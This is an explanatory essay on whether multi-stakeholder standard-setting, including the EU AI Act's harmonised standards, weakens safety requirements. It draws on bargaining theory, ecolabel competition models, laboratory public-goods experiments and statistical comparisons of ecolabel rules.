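# Does multi-stakeholder standard-setting weaken safety requirements?

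## How standards are agreed, and what it means to dilute one

A standard is a written set of requirements that a product, service or organisation must meet to carry a label, win a contract or satisfy a law. Governments write some standards, and companies write others for themselves. Many safety and sustainability standards come from multi-stakeholder bodies, in which several kinds of interested party formally take part in writing the rules, including the firms that will have to follow them. Labels for fish, timber and palm oil began this way, and more recently the European standards for artificial intelligence did too.

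People disagree about how broad participation affects a standard. Karin Kreider, writing as executive director of ISEAL, an alliance of sustainability standards bodies, argued in *Credible Standards Benefit from Multi-stakeholder Standard-setting* that it makes the required practices "both effective and attainable", and that people who helped to shape a standard are more willing to use it. By contrast, *Standard Development and Implementation* (2010), part of the National Research Council's report of an American workshop on certification, warned that a voluntary scheme that brings hostile viewpoints together may end up with "less-stringent consensus-based goals".

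Neither text is strong evidence. ISEAL admits only bodies that set standards in this way, so Kreider was defending her own organisation's entry rule. The workshop report records opinions, and most of the same participants thought a collaborative approach might still be the most effective. The two positions are also less opposed than they look, because a standard with weaker requirements can do more good if more firms use it.

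### From proposal to published standard

The names of the stages vary from body to body, but the order is much the same.

The first step is to write terms of reference, which set out what the standard is for, what it covers, who will draft it and by when. Founders and funders have most of the say over these terms, and a party that cares about something outside the scope has little to bargain over later. For example, the conservation group WWF and the consumer-goods company Unilever set up the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, in 1997. In 2010 the National Research Council noted that the Marine Stewardship Council's scheme did not address social concerns. Where a standard is to support an EU law, the European Commission writes the equivalent document, a standardisation request. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, describe a good deal of negotiation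 over the request before the Commission issues it, involving standards organisations, recognised civil society organisations (consumer, labour, environmental and similar groups) and national experts.

An editor or a small group then prepares a first draft, sometimes from an existing international text. The drafters choose the starting text, and anyone who wants something different has to argue for a change. Drafting is slow, skilled work, so it suits people whose employers will pay for their time.

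The draft goes to a working group, whose members go through it clause by clause and look for consensus. In standard-setting, consensus usually means agreement without sustained opposition from an important party, though some participants at the American workshop used the word to mean unanimity (one of them objected that science rests on evidence, not consensus). Under either meaning, a party with enough standing can hold up a clause by continuing to object. Critics expect firms to use this power to weaken requirements, but a campaign group whose endorsement the body needs can also use it to strengthen them.

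The next step is a fixed public comment period, when anyone may propose changes to the published draft. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC call theirs the Enquiry. For the first AI Act standard, it ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. National standards bodies had twelve weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status in the committee, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer body ANEC, could also comment.

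The drafters accept some comments, reject others and revise the draft. Outsiders often see little of this stage. In one large record of comments on sustainability standards, requests for weaker rules succeeded more often. ISEAL's credibility principles (2021) call for clear feedback to commenters. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission for more openness in the development of EU standards for AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

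Participants then vote, though often far fewer may vote than may speak. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, separates economic, environmental and social interests into three chambers so that none dominates. When ISEAL revised its own code of good practice, it consulted twice, in 2022 and 2023. Its technical committee recommended the result, and its board approved it on 29 November 2023. In Europe, a 2022 legal amendment allows only the national standards bodies to take decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. Hennessy and Mügge trace that change to the Commission's concern that some multinationals had collected more votes than the bodies representing everyone else.

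CEN and CENELEC normally hold a Formal Vote after the Enquiry. In October 2025 they announced that they could skip this vote for delayed AI standards if the Enquiry went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee then deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. The organisations called the measure exceptional and temporary, but commenters still lose influence, because a good objection to a weak or excessive clause may not change the version that firms apply first.

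Revision follows some years later, and the cycle starts again. Kreider sees revision as the moment when a participant can act as a critical friend and point out where the criteria fall short. But participants at the American workshop had noticed some schemes growing laxer over time in order to cover more of the market.

### What a standard demands

Stringency is how much a requirement demands of those who follow it, and there are two quite different things a requirement can demand.

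Substantive stringency is how strict a standard is about results. For example, a standard might set a maximum failure rate for an AI system on a specified test, such as missing no more than 2 of every 100 emergencies in a given set of recorded calls. Procedural stringency is how strict a standard is about documentation, planning and checking, whatever the result. A standard might, for instance, require the developer to keep a risk register that lists each known hazard and names a person responsible for it, and to review each entry every three months.

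A company can keep a flawless hazard register and still sell a dangerous product. Registers are still useful because people who look for problems sometimes find them, and where nobody yet has a good test for a hazard, a duty to look for it and record what was found may be the only enforceable rule available. But a single negotiation can add requirements to keep records while weakening requirements to achieve a safety result. A committee that cannot agree on a number can often agree that every developer should choose its own and document the choice, which makes the standard longer but removes the required result. The National Research Council described something close to this as systems-based standards, which call for a company to keep improving its management system but typically let the company define the starting point and the goals.

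The first AI Act standard is procedural. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, meaning the internal arrangements by which a company controls its own work. Other standards in the series involve harder, substantive questions. Hennessy and Mügge give the example of how much bias may remain in a system after the developer has tried to remove it, and they doubt that technical expertise can answer this.

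### Diluted compared with what?

Dilution is a loss of stringency relative to a stated baseline. The baseline needs to be stated because people who disagree about whether a committee weakened a standard are often comparing the same text with different baselines. Four are in common use.

An earlier draft is the easiest baseline to document because readers can compare the two texts directly. But drafters may start with stricter requirements than they expect to keep, or write something that no laboratory could test. Another body's standard gives some idea of what a different process would have produced, but the two bodies may cover different risks or recruit different firms. Expert advice adds technical judgement from outside the bargaining, though experts disagree and may have had no duty to consider cost. The last baseline is the level needed to meet the goal, such as the failure rate at which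 injuries fall to what the public has decided to accept. This baseline ultimately matters most, but people can measure it least often because it requires an agreed goal and good data on harm.

Suppose a multi-stakeholder body writes a standard for AI systems that answer a medical advice line. The test uses 1,000 recorded calls about real emergencies, and the standard limits how many the system may miss. The first draft allows 10. After working group discussions and public comments, the final standard allows 20. An industry association's own standard allows 50. A panel of emergency doctors had advised a limit of 5.

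Whether the final standard is diluted depends on what it is compared with. It permits 20 misses, twice as many as the first draft and four times as many as the doctors advised, so it is diluted compared with either. It is not diluted compared with the industry association's standard, because it is two and a half times as strict. If the parties' goal was for the system to do no worse than the nurses who used to take the calls, and nobody ever counted how many emergencies the nurses missed, nobody can say whether 20 is good enough.

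If the final text had also added a risk register and a yearly audit, its substantive requirements would be weaker than the first draft's, but its procedural ones would be stronger. Those who say the standard was weakened and those who say it was strengthened would both be partly right.

### A strict standard that few firms use

A voluntary standard protects nobody until firms adopt it. The total protection is roughly the number of firms that adopt the standard multiplied by the harm each prevents by doing so. A stricter standard prevents more harm per firm, but fewer firms will usually adopt it.

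Suppose the advice-line example now involves 100 firms, each handling 10,000 emergency calls a year. A firm that follows no standard misses 6% of these calls, or 600 a year. Suppose also that every firm that adopts a standard just meets its limit, both on the test and in real use. All these figures, including those for adoption, are invented.

| Limit on missed emergencies | Firms that adopt | Misses prevented per firm | Misses prevented in total |
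|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (doctors' advice) | 10 | 550 | 5,500 |
| 1% (first draft) | 25 | 500 | 12,500 |
| 2% (final standard) | 60 | 400 | 24,000 |
| 5% (industry association) | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

On these numbers, the diluted standard does the most good, but this doesn't show that dilution generally helps. If the looser limit had brought in only 30 firms, it would have prevented 12,000 misses, fewer than the first draft would have. The case for compromise therefore depends on an empirical claim about how many more firms will sign up, and in negotiations the firms themselves often make that claim.

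Another difficulty is that the firms that adopt a strict standard may be the ones that were already careful, so the certificate records good behaviour without causing much of it. Participants at the American workshop similarly complained that certification had no means of removing the worst performers and seemed to be sorting the market more than changing it.

### When a law relies on a standard

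The trade-off between stringency and uptake changes when the standard supports a law. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The law sets a general requirement, such as the AI Act's "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, and the standard supplies the detail.

The European Commission requests a standard, and the standards organisations accept the request and write the text. The Commission then assesses the result, usually with help from outside consultants, and if satisfied publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Publication gives the standard its legal force. Anyone who follows it then has a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes they meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's request for the AI standards repeats the AI Act's wording that a standard,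 or part of one, gives this presumption only for the requirements it addresses.

EN 18286, the quality management standard, has completed this process. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *Horizon Scanner* (2026), describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and says it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. A company that follows it gains no presumption of conformity on accuracy or bias.

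Firms can choose not to follow a harmonised standard, but they must then show by other means that they comply with the law. A committee writing such a standard therefore has much less reason to lower its demands to attract users. A weak clause also does more damage than it would in a voluntary label, because every firm that follows it can claim to have met the legal requirement.

However, the Act and the Commission's review together set a binding floor, a minimum fixed from outside that the negotiating body may exceed but not undercut. How firm this floor is depends on how precisely "appropriate" can be defined. Commission officials have no vote in the AI committees, but Hennessy and Mügge heard that officials had stepped in when drafts departed from the Act. They treat this cautiously because it rests on a few confidential interviews.

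The standards have come late. According to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin that same month. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for Enquiry only in May 2026.

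The European Union therefore postponed the Act's high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties were delayed by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification. They were delayed by twelve months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products that the laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. In the recitals, the legislators gave the missing standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. Wide participation may not be the main cause of the standards' lateness, since the subject was new and the committee had its instructions more than a year before the Act was published.

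Comparing drafts would not reveal this kind of delay, because the requirements can stay word for word the same. The delay still reduces protection, and some of that loss continues after the new dates. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that a firm puts on the market before the duties begin is generally exempt from them until the firm significantly changes its design, and so are further units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the others have no final deadline.

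## What bargaining theory and laboratory games predict

The best-known argument that negotiation weakens rules comes from the study of international agreements and is known as the law of the least ambitious program. The political scientist Arild Underdal made it in a 1980 book on managing fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. He wrote that where all significant parties must agree, and judge a measure only on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to ...". In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz (2006) set out his reasoning and then looked for cases where it fails.

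Underdal assumed that a decision needs everyone's consent and that each party judges a proposal only by the gains and losses it expects for itself. Under these assumptions, each party will block any measure it expects to leave it worse off than no agreement, so the party with the least to gain from a common rule sets the upper limit on what the group can agree to.

Two other assumptions are easier to miss. One is that without an agreement each party decides for itself, with no earlier common rule to fall back on. The other is that nobody offers the reluctant party anything in return for its consent. Underdal accepted that arguments, side-payments and political pressure sometimes change such a party's position. In 1998 he added that only a party the agreement cannot do without has a real veto. In a standards body, a small manufacturer's objection may therefore count for little, while a firm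 with half the market can probably block a clause.

Cary Coglianese of Harvard made a similar complaint about American regulators who tried to build agreement before deciding on a rule. In *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?* (2001), he argued that making consensus the goal creates or worsens at least six problems: settling for the lowest common denominator, vague wording, more time and expense, unrealistic hopes, new sources of conflict, and a preference for tractable subjects over important ones.

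Comparing drafts alone would not reveal the preference for tractable subjects, because that preference affects which subjects a body takes up. Coglianese and Allen (2003), in *Building Sector-Based Consensus*, found it in the Common Sense Initiative, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency. When participants ran into delays, they turned to training manuals and case studies, on which they could agree, and left more significant issues alone. Agreement did not reliably prevent legal challenges either. In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Coglianese found that people challenged the agency's negotiated rules in court at a higher rate than its rules overall. That comparison is weaker evidence if the agency tended to negotiate its most contentious rules.

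### Five parties and one number

Suppose five parties are negotiating how strict a standard should be, expressed as a single number. Their preferred levels are 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Each party dislikes a level above its preferred one as much as a level equally far below it, and if they fail to agree, the level is 0.

If a majority can decide, the result is 5, because the parties at 5, 7 and 8 would vote against anything lower and those at 3, 4 and 5 would vote against anything higher.

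Under unanimity, the party at 3 constrains the result most because it is the laxest. Having no standard, at 0, would leave it 3 away from its preferred level, so it accepts anything above 0 and below 6. The other four also prefer all those levels to 0. Everyone prefers 3 to anything lower, so the result lies between 3 and 6, depending on who makes the proposal. If the party at 3 can make a final offer, it offers 3, and the others accept. If the party at 8 can, it offers just under 6.

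So unanimity could produce a stricter standard here than majority voting would. Underdal's law limits how strict the standard can be, but the laxest party doesn't necessarily get the level it prefers.

The next cases add other parties. When the number of parties is even, the table gives a range because no majority can overturn any level between the two middle preferences.

| Parties' preferred levels | Result under unanimity | Result under majority voting |
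|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 3 to just under 6 | 5 |
| The same, plus one at 2 | 2 to just under 4 | 4 to 5 |
| The same, plus one at 9 | 3 to just under 6 | 5 to 7 |
| The same, plus two at 9 | 3 to just under 6 | 7 |

A newcomer at 2 accepts only levels below 4, so the ceiling drops from 6 to 4. A newcomer at 9 leaves the ceiling at 6, because the party at 3 still has to agree. Under majority voting, however, strict newcomers raise the result.

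The worry about wide participation is partly right, because under unanimity an additional party can weaken the strictest requirement that can pass but cannot strengthen it. However, only reluctant parties weaken it, so critics who object to "too many voices" need to specify whose. By this reasoning, adding consumer groups or researchers to a committee of firms does not make the standard less strict, and it may help if they get to write the draft. Adding another firm that would struggle to comply can make the standard weaker.

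The strict parties also have vetoes, but in this example they cannot credibly threaten to use them, because they prefer even a level of 3 to 0. The threat becomes credible if a campaign group would rather have no standard than a weak one. It might fear that its name would make a weak standard look respectable, or it might expect a legislature to act if the talks collapse. If the party at 8 will refuse anything below 5, the result has to lie between 5 and 6.

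The starting point matters as much as the voting rule. If a standard of 5 already exists and stays in force unless everyone agrees to change it, the parties at 7 and 8 will block any weakening, and those at 3 and 4 any strengthening. Unanimity then protects the existing standard, whether strict or lax. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the treaty on trade in endangered species, which requires two-thirds of the votes both to ban trade in a species and to lift a ban, so slightly more than a third can keep a ban in place. A body whose standard is this hard to change should take most care over the first edition, because a weak one will be hard to correct later.

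The order of voting can matter too. Suppose the five parties will vote first on a level of 5.5 and then, if that fails, on a level of 3. The party at 3 vetoes 5.5, knowing that the others will accept 3 rather than end up with nothing. If the order is reversed, the strict parties veto 3, knowing that the party at 3 will accept 5.5. Hovi and Sprinz use a two-party version of this example to show that the most ambitious proposal can pass under unanimity. The result depends on every party foreseeing the second vote and believing that there won't be a third.

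Real negotiators can also persuade the laxest party to move. When European governments negotiated limits on large combustion plants in the 1980s, they had to agree unanimously, and the United Kingdom wanted the weakest limits. Other members compensated its allies until it had none left, and it then gave way. When a standard has many clauses, a firm may also accept a harder test in exchange for lighter record-keeping. The example leaves out such trades because it reduces everything to one number.

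Formal rules are a poor guide to whether a veto exists in practice. In a database of international environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the decision rules on paper and 79% of those in use. Because groups that could vote often preferred not to, a standards body with majority voting in its statutes may still behave like the unanimity example until someone is willing to call a vote.

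### When a firm can choose another label

A firm that dislikes a voluntary standard can sometimes use a different one. In 1993 a coalition of campaign groups started the Forest Stewardship Council. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which gave its members more flexibility. *Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) uses this rivalry to introduce a model of labels with different sponsors. In the model, two labels can do less for the environment than the campaign group's label alone.

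*A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (2016), by the same economists, gives a more detailed version. Buyers cannot see how green a product is, so they rely on labels. All prefer greener products, but some will pay more for them than others. There are many small firms, and some can improve their products more cheaply than the rest. A campaign group sets its label to maximize the total environmental gain, which is the number of certified firms multiplied by the level they meet. An industry association sets its label to maximize total profit.

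Suppose one label has stringency *s* and the firms carrying it supply a share *N* of the potential buyers. In the model, the product then sells for (1 − *N*)*s*. Meeting the label costs a firm *cs*², where *c* is higher for less efficient firms, so each firm's profit is (1 − *N*)*s* − *cs*². The association chooses the stringency that maximizes this profit, *s* = (1 − *N*)/(2*c*). The campaign group raises stringency until profit falls to zero, at *s* = (1 − *N*)/*c*, because firms would give up a stricter label. The campaign group's label is therefore twice as strict as the association's if both are designed for the same group of equally efficient firms.

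The sponsors may set their standards for different firms, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 potential buyers and 50 firms that each sell one unit. Ten firms are efficient, with *c* = 1, and forty are not, with *c* = 2.5. If the campaign group set a level of 0.9, only the efficient firms could meet it, and the total gain would be 9. All fifty could meet a level of 0.2, for a total gain of 10, so the group chooses 0.2. The association makes the most money at 0.45, which shuts out the forty inefficient firms and keeps the price high. Its label is more than twice as strict as the campaign group's, but the total gain is only 4.5.

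Fischer and Lyon prove the general version. When each sponsor works alone and can offer only one level, the association's level may be stricter than the other sponsor's, but it always protects the environment less.

A weaker label also gives efficient firms an alternative, so the strict label has to lower its requirement to keep them. In the model, it has to lower it by exactly the level of the weaker label. Suppose there are 30 efficient firms and 10 inefficient ones, with the same costs and the same 100 buyers. A strict label alone can require 0.7 from each efficient firm, for a total gain of 21. If the industry adds a basic label at 0.1, the strict label can require only 0.6. The total falls to 19, because the 30 efficient firms each do 0.1 less and only the 10 inefficient firms do 0.1 more. With 10 efficient firms and 30 inefficient ones, the basic label raises the total from 9 to 11.

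A second label does harm mainly when it attracts few new firms and gives an easier option to many that would have met the stricter label. In Fischer and Lyon's full model, each sponsor chooses its level in response to the other. Competition may increase protection if each sponsor can offer only one level. But if each can offer several tiers, as building labels do with silver, gold and platinum, competition always protects less than the campaign group would on its own.

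That result depends on the assumptions. *Label Battles* (Poret, 2016) models competition between non-governmental labels, some pursuing a mission and some serving the market. Competition lowered the mission-driven label's standard but raised overall sustainability, after weighting. All these conclusions also depend on how buyers interpret labels. Fischer and Lyon assume that buyers know what each label means, whereas *But what does it mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2023) models buyers who must spend effort to find out.

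None of these sponsors is a multi-stakeholder body, but the models are still relevant to one, because a rival label changes what happens when talks fail. In the five-party example, the party that prefers 3 accepts levels close to 6 because the level will be 0 if talks fail. If it can join an industry label set at 3 instead, it can get the level it prefers and will agree to nothing else. The other four must then accept 3 or continue without it. A harmonised standard faces less of this risk, because the law still binds a firm that walks away.

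### Holding out

Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model consensus as a war of attrition. Two sides each back a proposal for a technical compatibility standard, the kind that lets different products work together. Neither can outvote the other, so the talks last until one concedes. Each side knows how good its own proposal is but not how good the other's is. The model allows no compromise or side payments, and neither side earns anything until the talks end.

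A side with a good proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. The better proposal therefore wins, which is one reason to let people argue. But the waiting uses up part of the benefit. The amount lost depends on vested interest, which is how much more the winner gains than the loser. If both sides would gain equally from the better proposal, the side with the worse one concedes at once.

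Delay can destroy much of a standard's benefit. Suppose each proposal's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the losing proposal's quality is 0.5. By Farrell and Simcoe's formula, waiting destroys 25% of the benefit if the winner gains twice as much as the loser, and 58% if the winner gains four times as much. The loss is greater when both proposals are good. If the losing proposal's quality is 0.8 and the winner gains twice as much, waiting destroys 64% of the benefit and only secures the slightly better of two good options. Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral participant with the power to break a deadlock can improve matters, even without knowing anything about the proposals.

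In the model, both sides lose by waiting and prefer either proposal to having no standard. Safety negotiations may be more lopsided, because a firm that would have to redesign its product can go on selling the old one while the committee argues. Such a firm can hold out because it is comfortable without a rule, so its persistence is weak evidence that its proposal is good. Farrell and Simcoe note that if small firms are keener than large ones to have a standard, attrition may favour the large firms' proposals.

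*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) provides some evidence on delay from a real committee system, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards that run the internet. The study covers 1993 to 2003, when commercial participation grew quickly. Simcoe measured that participation in each committee with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. As a comparison group, he used documents that the organisation publishes through the same process but does not endorse. People have little reason to fight over these documents, so he could use them to separate delay caused by conflict from ordinary slowness.

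Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days of work on a standard. Participation rose by about 30 points, which corresponds to roughly eight more months. The comparison group makes this much more persuasive than a simple correlation between participation and delay, though committees that attracted companies may also have had harder conflicts to settle for other reasons. Simcoe had no measure of how demanding the standards were, so the result concerns only the time they took.

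Companies weren't the only source of delay, since proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others. Simcoe suggests that these authors were less able or less willing to make concessions. For example, a company can offer to license a patent cheaply, while a university researcher with a favourite design may have little to offer in return. In his model, delay can also be useful, because a committee that waits may get better technology. Waiting becomes excessive when participants have conflicting interests and no cheap way to compensate the losers.

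### What a mixed group may know

The opposing theory is that a group whose members know different things can find better solutions. Lu Hong and Scott Page gave it a mathematical form in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, people search for the best solution to a hard problem, each with their own method. When one person gets stuck, another tries to improve the best solution so far, and the group stops only when nobody can make progress. The best individual performers tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places, so a randomly chosen group with a wider range of methods can do better, even though its average member is worse.

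Hong and Page's theorem holds only if the problem is hard enough that no single person always solves it. Each person must also be competent enough never to make a solution worse, and for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool must be able to improve it. The pool must be large enough that its best performers resemble one another, and the group drawn at random from it cannot be too small. Few standards committees are chosen at random, and a committee of twenty company lawyers and twenty campaigners may have only two ways of solving a problem.

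A more serious objection is that everyone in the model scores solutions the same way, so once somebody finds a better one, the rest recognise it and build on it. The parties in the five-party example could not do this, because moving from 5 to 6 helps the party at 8 and hurts the party at 3. More participants may still discover more, but a discovery doesn't settle a conflict over who should pay. Farrell and Simcoe's case without vested interest comes closest to Hong and Page's shared goal, and there too the better proposal wins uncontested.

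The same difficulty applies to one defence of negotiated rules. A contributor to *Collaborative Environmental Law*, a published debate on making policy by agreement, argues that many environmental questions have no right answer for science or economics to supply. That may justify letting the people affected settle the matter among themselves, but it gives little reason to expect diversity to produce a better answer in Hong and Page's sense, because their theorem applies only when there is a best solution that everyone would recognise.

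Both theories can apply to the same standard, each to different clauses. For the medical advice line, everyone may want the recorded test calls to be realistic. A nurse may know that some callers describe a heart attack as indigestion, and an engineer may know how a poor phone line affects the system, so combining their knowledge makes the test better. The parties' interests differ on how many missed emergencies to allow, because a lower limit costs the developer money and mostly benefits other people.

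Knowledge can still change the bargaining indirectly, by changing what a party prefers. If a committee member finds a cheaper way to comply, for example, the party at 3 might now prefer 5. The laxest party is then the one at 4, and the ceiling rises from 6 to 8. But the member has to share the discovery, and a developer who has found a cheaper method has some reason to keep quiet until the committee has set the level.

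### Games in which the lowest proposal binds everyone

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a rule because the experimenter chooses the rule and keeps everything else the same. The usual tool is the public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay towards something that benefits the whole group. Everyone would be better off if they all paid a lot, but each player is tempted to let the others pay.

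Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, ran such a game with 500 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. After two practice rounds, each group played ten rounds. A player who contributed points, up to 100, lost the square of that number, and each point contributed gave 10 to every player in the group, including the contributor. Players who think only of themselves contribute 5. If all ten do this, each earns 475, compared with 2,500 if all ten contribute 50.

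The experimenters compared five arrangements, with 100 students in each. In one, players could contribute whatever they liked. In two others, they could first join a coalition that required its members to contribute either the amount that was best for the coalition as a whole or half that amount. In the fourth, each coalition member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became compulsory for all members. The fifth applied this lowest-proposal rule to all ten players, who had no choice about joining. Anyone could contribute more than the minimum.

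| Arrangement | Average contribution, rounds 1–5 | Average contribution, rounds 6–10 | Players in the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 15.7 | 8.9 | none |
| Coalition with full requirement | 13.3 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Coalition with half requirement | 9.0 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Coalition, lowest proposal binds members | 16.3 | 13.4 | 5.1 |
| Lowest proposal binds all ten | 16.8 | 27.5 | all ten |

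The lowest-common-denominator rule, which sets the minimum at the smallest proposal, did best. When that minimum bound everyone, contributions rose as the game went on, whereas they collapsed under free choice. A player who proposes a high minimum runs little risk, because it takes effect only if everybody else has proposed at least as much. Some groups worked this out and moved towards 50. Others stayed low because one or two players kept proposing very little, and over the last five rounds the average group captured only 58% of the possible gain.

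Although the experiment had 500 students, each arrangement supplies only ten independent observations, because players in a group react to each other. In a group-level comparison over all ten rounds, the lowest-proposal rule for everyone outperformed free choice only at the 10% significance level, which is weak evidence. The difference is much larger in the last five rounds. Dannenberg and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Henrik Orzen, in which groups of four playing under the same rule often reached full efficiency by the final round.

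In the coalition game, halving the requirement attracted no extra members, though theory predicted that it would double the coalition from three to six, and average contributions fell. Letting members set the requirement themselves did attract more, about five on average, and they contributed 83% of what was best for the coalition. These players seem to have cared about having a say, and about being able to lower the minimum when many others stayed out. That gives some support to the claim that people are more willing to use a standard they helped to write. The results also give a reason to doubt a firm that promises wider uptake in return for a looser limit.

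Making commitments hard to reverse can reduce cooperation. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) tested a rule, modelled on the Paris climate agreement, that stopped players from lowering their commitments. Players cooperated less under the rule, possibly because people who know they cannot go back start cautiously. The rule worked better with a binding minimum based on the lowest common denominator. So the veto that protects an existing standard from being weakened may also make the parties more cautious when they write the first one.

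Students playing for small stakes cannot show how a firm behaves when a clause would force it to drop a product line. The players in Magdeburg earned an average of €10.68 from the game, plus one euro for turning up. They decided for themselves, whereas a committee member answers to an employer. They made anonymous proposals through a computer and knew exactly what each contribution would cost and yield. They could not hire experts, stall for a year or threaten to join another scheme.

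A larger problem is that all ten players were identical. Each would have liked a common minimum of 50, so none resembled the party at 3. The experiment tests whether people with the same interests can cooperate when any of them could hold the group back, whereas Underdal's argument is about people with different interests. Dannenberg and colleagues acknowledge that differences in wealth, costs and benefits may explain why lowest-denominator agreements between countries are often weak.

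A small change to their game shows how much this could matter. Suppose one player gets only 2 from each point that anyone contributes, while the other nine still get 10. If all ten must contribute the same amount *m*, this player earns 20*m* − *m*², which is largest at *m* = 10. At *m* = 50, this player would lose 1,500. The lowest proposal is therefore 10, although the other nine would like 50. The nine still earn 900 each, about twice the 435 they could expect if all ten players chose their own contributions to maximize their own earnings, but much less than the 2,500 they would each earn if everyone contributed 50.

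One remedy is to set different requirements for different parties. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* (Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt, 2014) starts from earlier experiments in which players with unequal means tended to contribute equal shares of what they had. A standard can similarly demand more of large firms or of riskier products. The parties would then have to negotiate how much the requirements differ as well as how strict they are overall, and a firm facing some of the strictest requirements would have a new reason to object.

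## Statistical comparisons of ecolabels and of public decisions

Fischer and Lyon's model predicts that an industry association's label will protect the environment less than a campaign group's label when each is the only label available. Darnall, Ji and Potoski's *The institutional design of ecolabels* compared the rules of 189 ecolabels, marks indicating that a product meets an environmental standard. The labels came from governments, industry associations and independent sponsors, meaning environmental groups and standard-setting organisations with no industry affiliation. Industry labels had the weakest rules and independent labels the strongest.

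### Seven rules that a label has or lacks

The labels' managers supplied the data. The Ecolabel Index directory listed 436 labels in January 2013. Of these, 352 had headquarters in an OECD country, were operating in July 2014 and published contact details. The directory already held complete answers for 87 of them. The researchers surveyed the managers of the other 265, and 102 replied.

The comparison covers seven rules. Three concern environmental performance, two concern monitoring, and two concern conformance, meaning what happens when a product falls short and how much the public can see. The last row is the sum of the percentages above it.

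| Rule | Government (31 labels) | Independent (117) | Industry (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: users must supply metrics or data | 90% | 79% | 93% |
| Performance: sponsor assesses the label's impacts | 71% | 70% | 46% |
| Performance: users must improve over time | 61% | 62% | 44% |
| Monitoring: third-party audit | 68% | 64% | 49% |
| Monitoring: third-party certification | 55% | 68% | 54% |
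| Conformance: corrective action reports | 65% | 80% | 68% |
| Conformance: public assessments or audit reports | 36% | 38% | 24% |
| Average number of rules, out of seven | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Independent labels had four of the rules significantly more often than industry labels did, at the 5% level: impact assessment, improvement over time, third-party audits and third-party certification. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the table allows 21 comparisons between pairs of sponsors, of which about one should pass the 5% test by luck, and five did. The evidence for ranking independent sponsors above governments is much weaker. The two differed on only two rules, both only at the 10% level, and their averages are almost the same.

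Industry labels make up 30% of the 352 labels but only 22% of the sample. Darnall and colleagues suspect that industry sponsors with weak rules were less willing to answer, which would make the true gap wider. That is plausible, but managers described their own labels in every case, and some independent sponsors may also have overstated the strength of their rules.

A larger limitation is that the survey recorded whether a rule exists, not how strict it is, so the scores mostly measure procedural stringency. A label that only requires a factory to report its energy use scores the same as one that also caps it. The requirement to improve over time comes closest to measuring substantive stringency, but a product could meet it by improving 1% from a very poor starting point.

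The sponsor categories also only loosely match the question about participation. A label that one environmental group runs alone counts as independent, and a body in which companies vote alongside campaigners may too. The study gives fairly good evidence that industry associations write weaker procedural rules when they are in charge, but it can't show what happens when companies share control.

### Good procedure and strict requirements

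In *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, van der Ven scored ecolabel organisations mainly from their public documents rather than from managers' answers. He covered all 123 organisations he could find in 2013 that ran an environmental label in more than one country and met his other criteria.

Van der Ven's index contains 38 recommendations, drawn from ten guidelines by bodies such as ISEAL and the International Organization for Standardization. They include publishing every active standard, involving people with relevant expertise, having sanctions for firms that stop complying, and helping disadvantaged groups to take part. An organisation got 0, 1 or 2 points on each recommendation that applied to it, and van der Ven divided its total by the maximum it could have scored. The average score was 0.54 and the lowest was 0.12. The Forest Stewardship Council had the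 highest score, 0.97.

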